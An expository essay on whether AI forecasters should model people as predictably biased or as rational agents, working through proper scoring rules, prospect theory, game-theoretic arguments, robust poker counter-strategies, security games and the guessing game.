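# Should AI forecasters model predictable human bias or idealized rational actors?

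## Predicting a choice, judging it and advising on it

Many forecasts depend on people's choices. To predict the reach of a vaccination campaign, the price of a share or the outcome of a negotiation, a forecaster needs some model of how people choose. Economists have long used a rational model, in which each person picks the option that best serves their goals given what they know. Psychologists have documented many departures from that model, some regular enough to predict.

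The choice of model now matters for AI too, because AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. However, the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) described a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

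### A sure $5 or a chance of $12

Suppose people choose between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of $12 and a 50% chance of nothing, and 65% of them take the $5. The gamble's expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, is 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × $0 = $6. A forecaster who assumes that everyone maximizes expected value gives taking the $5 a probability of 0.

The Brier score measures how bad such a forecast is. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, or (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rational model's forecast of 0% scores 1 each time someone takes the $5 and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.65. That is much worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no knowledge would get by always saying 50%. A forecast of 65% scores 0.35² = 0.1225 when a person takes the $5 and 0.65² = 0.4225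 when a person gambles, which averages out at 0.2275.

The general result takes two lines. If a share q of people take the $5, the expected loss from a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so the true frequency is the single best forecast. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can do no better than to state what they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast scores worse.

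The formula doesn't depend on why people choose as they do, so accuracy alone gives no reason to assume rationality. The assumption helps only when it brings p closer to q, which it sometimes does. A forecast of 0% has an expected loss of q, so it beats the coin toss whenever fewer than a quarter of people depart from the model. If only 5% of people took the $5, the rational forecast would have an expected loss of 0.05, so close to the best possible 0.0475 that few people would bother to improve it.

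Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for the US Weather Bureau. The worry was that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and report whatever scored well. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles all the figures above.) Brier also warned against forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, and a forecaster who treats everyone as an expected-value maximizer makes this mistake. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is harsher. If even one person took the $5, the 0% forecaster would receive an infinite penalty.

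Some natural-looking rules lack the property. Suppose the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the $5 case the average reward is 0.35 + 0.3p, so a forecaster who knows that the true share is 65% does best by announcing 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show that a linear score like this encourages people to overstate the probability of the most likely outcome.

Developers also use proper scores to train AI forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one language model on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward for each version. The Brier reward cut the model's average Brier score on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The five versions still differed in how closely their stated probabilities matched observed frequencies.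 A proper rule therefore determines which report is best, but not how a model with limited training will fall short of it.

Real choices between gambles somewhat resemble the invented one. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used human answers to 9,831 such problems, which it illustrates with a choice between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with those of an expected-value maximizer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Expected value is evidently of some use in predicting what people will pick, though it leaves out a good deal that affects their choices.

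### Rational by which model?

A choice is rational only by the standard of some stated model. Maximizing expected value is a crude model because it treats the twelfth dollar as worth as much as the first. Expected utility is more flexible. It replaces each payoff with a utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the person, then weights the utilities by their probabilities and adds them up as before. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the dollars won. The sure $5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √12, or 1.73. By this model, taking the $5 is correct and reflects caution rather than error, though whether caution makes sense over so small a sum is a separate question.

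Expected utility owes its standing to a theorem summarized in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, a 1988 chapter by Bell, Raiffa and Tversky. If a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they must choose as if they had assigned a probability to each state of the world and a utility to each outcome, then picked the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. One condition, transitivity, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The conditions do not restrict what people value.

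A better utility function does not by itself make the forecast accurate. If everyone is given the square-root utility, the model predicts that 100% will take the $5, for an expected loss of 0.35, which is still worse than forecasting 50%. Letting people differ helps far more. If 65% of them are cautious and 35% are not, a model made up entirely of rational people predicts the split exactly. So does a model in which everybody would prefer the gamble after careful thought but the word "certain" misleads 65% of them. Only the second model implies that anyone has made a mistake, but because both make the same forecast, they get the same score on this one choice under any scoring rule.

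From here on, a bias is a systematic, and so predictable, departure from a stated normative model of what a person should choose. Noise is unsystematic variation, which a forecaster can predict only as a spread. (Turtel and colleagues instead use "bias" and "noise" to describe errors in a forecaster's probabilities.) If the normative model is expected value, the 65% share is evidence of bias. Random slips alone could not produce it, because no more than half of people would end up with the $5 if they picked the better option at least as often as the worse one. If the model is the square-root utility, the lean towards the $5 is not a bias. Variation that the forecaster cannot explain also sets a minimum loss. Even a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.2275, unless the forecaster learns something that distinguishes one person from another.

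When the result also depends on other people's choices, the standard rational model is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with each move equally likely. But against someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, paper wins more often than it loses, while the equilibrium mixture only breaks even. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best reply only if the other players follow the same equilibrium, so a player who wants to win needs an accurate description of the actual opponent.

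People depart from equilibrium more in some games than in others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, report a correlation of 0.62 between equilibrium predictions and human choices in simple games that people play only once. They also point out that playing a game well is different from predicting how people play it, because equilibrium play is a poor guide to the choices of people who regularly depart from it.

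### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive analysis

Writers on decision making used to divide the field into "is" and "ought", and Bell and colleagues added a third category. In their terms, descriptive analysis studies how people actually think and choose. Normative analysis works out how an idealized, fully rational person should choose, usually from axioms such as transitivity. Prescriptive analysis looks for ways to help real people, who have limited attention and mixed feelings, choose better.

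A descriptive model succeeds if it matches observed choices, a normative model if it offers an acceptable idealization of rational choice, and a prescriptive method if people who use it make better decisions. Evidence against a model in one role therefore need not count against it in another. The 65% who take the $5 show that expected-value maximization does not accurately describe how people choose, but rejecting it as a standard requires arguing that it is a poor account of good choice.

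A medical experiment that Bell and colleagues retell illustrates prediction, judgment and advice with a single decision. Patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after a year and 38 are alive after five years. With treatment B, all 100 live through it, 79 are alive after a year and 26 are alive after five. Some participants saw these figures as survival rates, and others saw them as death rates. Of those shown survival rates, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those shown death rates.

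To predict a choice here, a forecaster has to know which wording the person saw. Under the usual normative theory, wording should not matter because the information is identical, but the gap implies that at least 24% of people would change their answer with the phrasing. The theory alone does not determine which treatment is better. Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, describes normative analysis as identifying the best course of action given the decision maker's values, and here that depends on how a patient weighs an early risk of death against a better chance of living past five years.

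Advising people takes more than showing them both wordings. Those who saw both gave answers close to those for death rates, perhaps because deaths are more vivid. Most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves wanted to change one of their answers but were unsure which. Bell and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem by matching the two treatments so that 78 of every 100 patients have the same outcome under either, which leaves the decision to rest on the other 22. With slight rounding against treatment A, the decision comes down to one question: would you give up the certainty of dying between one and five years from now for an even chance of dying during treatment or living beyond five years? Someone who says yes should choose A. Bell and colleagues warn that a patient may care about something the simplified version leaves out, such as regret, and that a clever adviser can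 lead a person to a preference they never had.

The roles are easy to confuse, partly because the same mathematics can serve in all of them. Bell and colleagues observe that economists mostly use utility-maximizing agents as a first approximation to behaviour, with no intention of advising anyone. *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* argues that researchers who confuse statements about what people do with statements about what they ought to do make worse predictions and give less useful advice.

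### What to do with a prediction

Whether AI forecasters should model biased humans or ideal agents involves two questions. The first is which model best predicts people's choices, and a proper score can settle that by comparing forecasts with what people chose. A sound argument for taking the gamble is not enough to predict how many people will take it. The second question is what a system should do with its prediction, which depends on whom the system serves and what that person wants. A shop could use the 65% figure to set a price, and a researcher could use it to plan an experiment. The correct figure is the same for both, and for a person who asks which option to take. But that person also needs help working out which option is right for them, because the $5 could be the popular choice and still be wrong for them.

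According to *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026), designers who start from a normative view of decision-making tend to build systems that recommend the best option or flag departures from it, while those who start from a descriptive view tend to build systems that support the user's own way of deciding.

Current language models vary in how well they keep prediction and judgement apart. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) presented six models with 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups, and asked both who was likely to be picked and who should be. Each model's score is the share of scenarios in which it treated the candidates equally when deciding, minus the same share when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52 because they often predicted unequal treatment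 but recommended it much less often. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in most answers to both kinds of question and scored −0.14, or +0.02 once the researchers dropped an instruction to choose a single candidate. The score does not measure whether predictions are right. Deleting one cue word, such as "likely" or "should", moved a model's average by as much as 0.46, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores, though it also shifts with the wording.

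*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which a person witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The models nearly always rated reporting the crime as right, but they predicted much less often that people would report it, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. Their answers about what they themselves would do were closer to their moral judgments than to their predictions. The experiment did not compare those predictions with records of what witnesses actually do.

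## Reasons to model people as rational

A proper score shows which forecast was better once people have chosen, but a forecaster has to pick a model before then, often with few records of similar choices. Several arguments support starting from the assumption that people are rational. The journal *Management Science* published a well-known dispute about one of them in 1982 and 1983.

### What a player needs to know about an opponent

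In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) started from the view that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, so a player can assign one to an opponent's move just as to tomorrow's weather. A rational player maximizes expected utility given such beliefs, but rationality doesn't require any particular beliefs about other people. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) summarizes their argument that whether an opponent is rational is an empirical question, as is what the opponent wants. A player therefore needs only a forecast of the opponent's move and a best reply to it, and two rational players who do this may not end up at a Nash equilibrium. Kadane and Larkey suggested using cognitive psychology to make the forecast.

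A game in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) shows why a player might need to know more about the other person than that they are rational. Two people each choose A or B without talking. They get $3 each if both choose A and $1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets $2. Let q be the chance that the other person chooses A. Then A pays 3q on average and B pays 2q + (1 − q), so A is better only if q is above one half. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, so a rational person could choose either.

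Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this approach discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so anyone who knows that a player is rational and cares only about these payoffs can forecast defection without seeing any past games. Harsanyi added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

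Kadane and Larkey continued the exchange the next year with *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, which blames the confusion partly on poor testing of models. Shubik (1983) responded in the same issue with *Comment on "The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts"*. Rothkopf (1983) looked for middle ground in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*. With competitive bidding in mind, Rothkopf proposed models in which both rational analysis and other factors influence the competitors.

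Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that play must form a correlated equilibrium under two assumptions. The first is common knowledge of rationality: everyone maximizes expected utility, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second is a common prior, which means that players with the same information would hold the same probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if a mediator had drawn a combination of moves at random and privately told each player their own move, and nobody could gain by disobeying. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, this can narrow the forecast to a single pair of moves. In the A-or-B game, it allows both-A, both-B and any lottery between them, so the forecast for A could be anything from 0 to 100%.

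The argument depends heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which, without it, two rational players each expect to win 3 from the other, because each is confident of outguessing the other. He defends the assumption on the grounds that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, point out that an outsider could bet with both players and be sure never to lose. They consider it irrational for a group to leave itself open to such bets, and they derive the common prior from that requirement. Both defences describe ideal reasoners, so a forecaster still needs evidence that the people in question share beliefs with one another. Larrouy and Lecouteux also object that theories of this kind derive the players' beliefs from the choices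 they are supposed to explain.

Kadane and Larkey have the stronger case on prediction, because their approach can use Harsanyi's information. A player who is 95% sure that the other player is rational and selfish should put the chance of defection in the prisoner's dilemma at 95% or higher. If there is little reason to believe that the other player is rational, or if rationality allows several outcomes, the player needs other evidence about behaviour.

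### Billiard players and surviving firms

In a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman defended the rational model by arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, so unrealistic assumptions are no reason to reject it. For example, expert billiard players do not solve equations before each shot, but a forecaster could predict their shots well by assuming that they do.

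This argument addresses the objection that nobody calculates expected utilities in their head. But it justifies a model only by how accurately it predicts, so it cannot support one that predicts badly. If 65% of people take the sure $5, they are not acting as if they maximized expected value. The billiard example also depends on practice. A player sees where every ball goes and takes thousands of shots, while most people choose a pension or a cancer treatment only a few times.

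Friedman also argues that under competition, firms that come close to maximizing profit, whether by calculation, habit or luck, prosper and grow, while the others lose money and shrink. For this to make the survivors rational, mistakes must lose firms money, and the firms that make them must change or leave the market before conditions shift. Even then, a firm only has to do better than its rivals, who may all share the same error. *Assumptions of rationality and equilibrium in strategy research* (Bromiley and Papenhausen, 2003) argues that assuming optimal managers and markets in equilibrium leads researchers on business strategy to dubious conclusions. Voters and patients face no such selection. In financial markets, traders who profit from other people's errors also push prices somewhat towards their correct level.

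Learning takes time even for a well-designed algorithm. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard class of learning rules for repeated games whose total shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. People who face a decision only a few times in their lives may well still make beginners' mistakes the last time.

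### When the policy changes

Another argument is that a model of people's goals should still work in new situations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern fitted to past behaviour reflects how people responded to the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people with the same goals respond differently, so the pattern no longer holds.

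One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose people have 40 years to live and like to spread their spending evenly. Ignoring interest, a permanent raise of $1,000 a year increases their spending by $1,000 a year. An economist who has seen only permanent raises might conclude that people spend every extra dollar. If the government then makes a single payment of $1,000, that rule predicts $1,000 of extra spending this year, while a model of people's goals predicts $25, because they spread the payment over 40 years.

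Households matched neither forecast when the US government sent out one-off payments in 2008. Parker, Souleles and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Consumer Spending and the Economic Stimulus Payments of 2008* that households spent 12% to 30% of the money on nondurable goods and services within three months. Some may have been perfectly rational but unable to borrow, while others may have found the money hard to save.

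Lucas's argument supports modelling whatever stays the same when policy changes, which could include people's biases as well as their goals. If people habitually neglect delayed costs, that habit may be a more reliable guide to behaviour under a new tax rule than an economist's guess about their goals. A descriptive model that includes the habit could then forecast the new rule's effect, which a table of past responses could not do.

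### Too few observations

A wrong model can also forecast better than an accurate method that has too little data. Suppose 5% of people take the sure $5 in the earlier choice. The expected-value model predicts 0%, so its squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. If a forecaster instead observes n people at random and predicts the share who took the $5, the average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95/n, or 0.0475/n. The expected-value model therefore has the lower average error when the sample has fewer than 19 people.

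The advantage disappears when the model is badly wrong. If 65% take the $5, a forecast based on a single observation is more accurate on average than the model's forecast of 0%, and the equally simple forecast of 50% is more accurate on average than one based on ten observations. Scarce data therefore support using a simple model, but they support the rational model only when people behave roughly as it predicts. A forecaster can also start from a simple model and depart from it as observations arrive, as some poker programs do.

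### A guarantee against any opponent

Unlike the arguments above, which concern what people will do, the worst-case argument is about how to act when a forecast might be wrong. Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality does not require assigning a probability to everything, and a player facing a stranger may have no good basis for assigning one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can do without a model of the opponent's biases. Every such game has a value, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee against the strongest possible opponent. An equilibrium strategy guarantees that payoff, and if the opponent makes mistakes, the player's average payoff can only stay the same or rise. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value is 0.

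Modeling the opponent as rational can miss a chance to win more. Against the earlier opponent who plays rock half the time, always playing paper would win an average of 0.25 a round. But if the forecast is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, that strategy loses 1 a round.

The guarantee does not hold in games where players share interests. In the A-or-B game, choosing A is part of an equilibrium, but a player who chooses A gets nothing if the other person chooses B. Where the guarantee does hold, a player can rely on it even if they expect the other side to make mistakes.

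### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The player starts with a model of the opponent and chooses a number p between 0 and 1 for how far to trust it. In a modified version of the game, a draw before each round forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise leaves the opponent free to play as well as possible. The player, who cannot see the draw, computes an equilibrium of this modified game and uses their side of it in the real one. This gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

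Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. A player who models the opponent as playing rock half the time has three possible responses.

| Trust in the model (p) | Response | Average win if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

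When trust is low, the free opponent can hide the tendency towards rock by playing more paper and scissors, which leaves the player nothing to exploit. At intermediate levels of trust, the player favours paper but keeps some rock to beat the scissors that an opponent would use against paper. This earns 0.17, two-thirds of the possible gain, for one-third of the risk. Using a weighted coin to choose between the equilibrium strategy and always playing paper could earn the same amount, but its worst-case loss would be 0.67.

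Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally safe strategy earns more against the model. Let v be the value of the game and ε the response's largest possible shortfall from v. In the modified game, the response earns p times its payoff against the model, plus (1 − p)(v − ε), because the free opponent does as much damage as possible. Any other strategy with a worst-case shortfall of ε or less earns at least as much against the free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more overall, which is impossible because the response is already the best strategy in the modified game.

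They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built models of seven poker programs from records of their play, then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each. They set p so that the restricted response could lose at most about 100 units a hand. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 a hand. The table gives results for four of the seven programs, and the averages cover all seven plus a near-equilibrium program.

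| Target program | Near-equilibrium play against target | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best response to A60 won heavily against A60 and lost to every other program. The restricted response won much less from A60, but still six times as much as near-equilibrium play. However, the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same opponents, better than three of the seven restricted responses. So a player who doesn't know the opponent gains little by guessing who it is. Johanson and colleagues got better results from the method by using a program that switched among four restricted responses according to how well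 each was doing. This program also won more than near-equilibrium play did against two programs that none of the responses had targeted.

A rational model is a cautious default until there is enough evidence to model an opponent's actual behavior. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that with fewer than 100,000 observed poker games, trusting the opponent model more made a restricted response both riskier and less profitable against the real opponent. This was partly because the model predicted a call by default in situations the opponent had never faced in the observed games. Their remedy sets trust separately for each situation. In one version, trust is proportional to n/(n + 1), where n is the number of observed opponent actions in that situation. With no observations, trust is zero and the program prepares for the strongest possible play. The new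 strategies avoided the losses at every sample size, although they gained very little from 100 or 1,000 games.

Newer methods limit the agent's losses while it learns. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent calculates the worst-case expected loss of each new strategy before playing it and rejects any that exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model can then reduce winnings but cannot push expected losses over the limit. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, setting p to 0.5 against one badly flawed opponent captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exposure. The calculation requires searching the whole game, which makes it impractical for very large games. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit even to moves made only to learn about the opponent.

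Müller and colleagues' algorithm limits the total loss over a series of games. It starts by playing almost entirely by the equilibrium while running a learning rule alongside. Whenever it estimates that the equilibrium is doing poorly, it restarts the learning rule with double the weight. In symmetric zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every move, the expected total loss never exceeds a fixed amount, however long play continues. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

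### Guards and attackers

Security planning applies these ideas to human attackers. In a security game, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the guards picks one to attack. The standard solution assumes the attacker makes the best choice. The two sides may value the targets differently, so the game may not be zero-sum, and the equilibrium guarantee can then fail.

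Suppose one guard protects two targets. If an attack on the first succeeds, the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If an attack on the second succeeds, the attacker gains 5 and the defender loses 20. The standard solution guards the first target two-thirds of the time. The attacker can then expect to gain 3.33 from either target, and the solution assumes that he will choose the first, which gives the defender an expected loss of 3.33. If he chooses the second instead, the expected loss is 13.33. Guarding the first target only a third of the time limits the expected loss to 6.67 whichever target he attacks, so planning for the worst case leads to a different plan from assuming a rational attacker.

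In *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play the attacker in 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. Defenders did significantly better with a method that allowed for imprecise choices and for a tendency to see the guards as more evenly spread than they were. That method still assumed a good deal about attackers, and the same research group later developed a more cautious method, MATCH. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss, and needs no detailed model of behaviour.

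In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) compared MATCH with a model fitted to how people weigh rewards, penalties and the chance of meeting a guard. The fitted model did significantly better over 11,102 games with 547 people. They also tested security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than paid online workers. Against the experts, the fitted model still beat the method that assumed perfect rationality, but its lead over MATCH was smaller. In a larger game, it needed enough data to beat MATCH. These attackers were volunteers playing for small rewards, so the results are weaker evidence about real attackers, who have more at stake and more time to plan.

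### When each argument holds

Harsanyi's argument works when there is good evidence that the players are rational and know each other to be rational, and when the game leaves rational players few options. The "as if" defence holds wherever the rational model predicts well, which is most likely among experienced people who get quick, clear feedback. Competition strengthens this defence if people who make mistakes have to change or drop out. Lucas's critique applies to a new policy when the forecaster knows people's goals and those goals will persist. Scarce data favour the rational model only if people's departures from it cause less error than the noise in the sample.

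The worst-case argument for modelling people as rational applies only in two-player zero-sum games, when a player cares more about avoiding losses than about exploiting the opponent's mistakes. It matters most when opponents can adapt, because they can exploit a player who relies on predictions of their behaviour.

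## Models of predictable error and how well they predict

Knowing that people dislike losses or like to play safe is not enough to forecast a choice, because several such tendencies may apply at once and favour different options. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, distinguish a behavioural "insight", such as loss aversion, from a "foresight", a model that combines insights into a numerical prediction. The best-known foresights change some steps of a rational calculation.

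### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. It keeps the form of expected utility but replaces each outcome's utility with a value v, which depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss from some reference point, and its probability with a decision weight w. A gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is then worth

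w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + …

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a revised version with estimates for a typical participant:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar count for slightly less. The 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, so a 1% chance counts as 5.5% and a 99% chance as 91%. (The revised version also ranks the outcomes before weighting them, which makes no difference to a gamble with a single prize.)

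In the earlier choice between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $12, the $5 has a value of 4.12 and the $12 a value of 8.91. The 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42, so the gamble is worth 0.42 × 8.91, or about 3.7. That is less than 4.12, so the theory predicts that people take the $5. The value function alone would predict the opposite, because half of 8.91 is 4.45, which is more than 4.12.

This prediction is still all or nothing, so it scores no better than giving everyone a square-root utility did. To forecast a share, researchers usually add a rule that makes people choose the better option more often but not always:

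P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[V(A) − V(B)]))

V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two options, and η measures how reliably people choose the one with the higher value. When η is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the higher-valued option. A forecaster who has seen 65% of people take the $5 can match that share by setting η to 1.65. The real test is predicting a choice the forecaster has not seen. If the prize rises to $16, V(B) becomes 4.83, and the formula with the same η predicts that only 24% will take the $5.

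Adding noise to a model of choice greatly improves its forecasts. Plonsky and colleagues fitted prospect theory to 182 choice problems and used it to predict the share of people choosing each option in 48 others. Adding noise reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 37 percentage points to 14.

They also express a model's accuracy as the number of people a forecaster would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The forecast of 0% was worth 19 people in the earlier example where only 5% took the $5. Prospect theory was worth one person without noise and seven with it. BEAST, a model that adds the results of a few simulated draws to each gamble's expected value, was worth 15. BEAST had the advantage of more training data, and some of the researchers had helped develop it.

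An open contest gave a fairer comparison. Teams had 210 problems to learn from and submitted 20 models, which then predicted choices in 60 new problems. The winning model fed BEAST's predictions and psychological components into a machine-learning algorithm, and it predicted as accurately as the average choices of 24 people would. The best model without machine learning came second, with accuracy equivalent to 23 people. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with accuracy equivalent to 15.

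### Ten thousand choices between gambles

A flexible algorithm is unlikely to learn how people choose from only 210 problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems answered online by an average of 16 people each. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 of these problems. Liu and colleagues later used the same set to test language models.

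They trained neural networks to find the best-fitting curve for utility or probability weighting, instead of assuming a particular one. They then tested each theory on about 1,000 problems not used to fit it. The table gives the share of problems in which a model favoured the option that most people chose.

| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, best-fitting utility function | 81.4% |
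| Prospect theory, best-fitting curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.8% |

Prospect theory gains less than one point over expected utility. This small gap makes the rational model look better than it is, for two reasons. The fitted utility function treated gains and losses differently, so the rational model already included some of prospect theory's psychology. And forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same on this measure, so it misses errors in the predicted share.

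The unrestricted network did better mainly because it could compare the two gambles. In expected utility and prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is, but Peterson and colleagues found that the value people place on an outcome depends on what else is on offer. Their mixture of theories captures most of this effect by blending familiar parts for each problem: two value functions, only one of which is loss-averse, and two weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities unchanged. People therefore seem to be loss-averse in some problems and much less so in others, so a forecaster who applies the same degree of loss aversion to every problem will often be wrong.

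Other researchers have used the same data to look for new theories and biases. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), a computer searched for formulas that balanced accuracy against simplicity and rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) trained a small network on the choices and searched its predictions for patterns that no utility function could produce if people prefer more money to less and choose without noise. Prospect theory is better established as a useful model than as an explanation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which uses a version of it to compare language models, treats the fitted parameters as a summary of behaviour, not as the mechanism behind it.

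### The guessing game

When people's payoffs depend on each other's choices, a forecaster also has to model what each person expects the others to do. In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to the target, two-thirds of the average, wins a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Since the average cannot exceed 100, the target cannot exceed 66.7, so nobody has reason to pick a higher number. But if nobody goes above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument without end leaves only 0.

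In level-k reasoning, people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as picking at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and the pattern continues, with a level-k player choosing 50 × (2/3)^k. If the group's average turns out to be 37, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24.7.

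| Player | Choice | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.7 |

Winning depends on thinking slightly further ahead than the other players, so the level-3 player loses to the level-2 player by reasoning one step too far, and the equilibrium player does worst.

Level-k players oddly assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. In the cognitive hierarchy model, proposed by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong in 2004, each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. The share of people at level k is e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average level, often about 1.5. At that value, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average choice would be 40, so the player chooses two-thirds of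 that, 26.7, instead of the 22.2 a level-2 player chooses in the level-k model.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play the two-thirds game in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13. The average in the first round was 36.7, so the best choice was about 25. Nobody chose 0, about a quarter of the players chose numbers close to level 2, and no more than a tenth went to level 3 or beyond.

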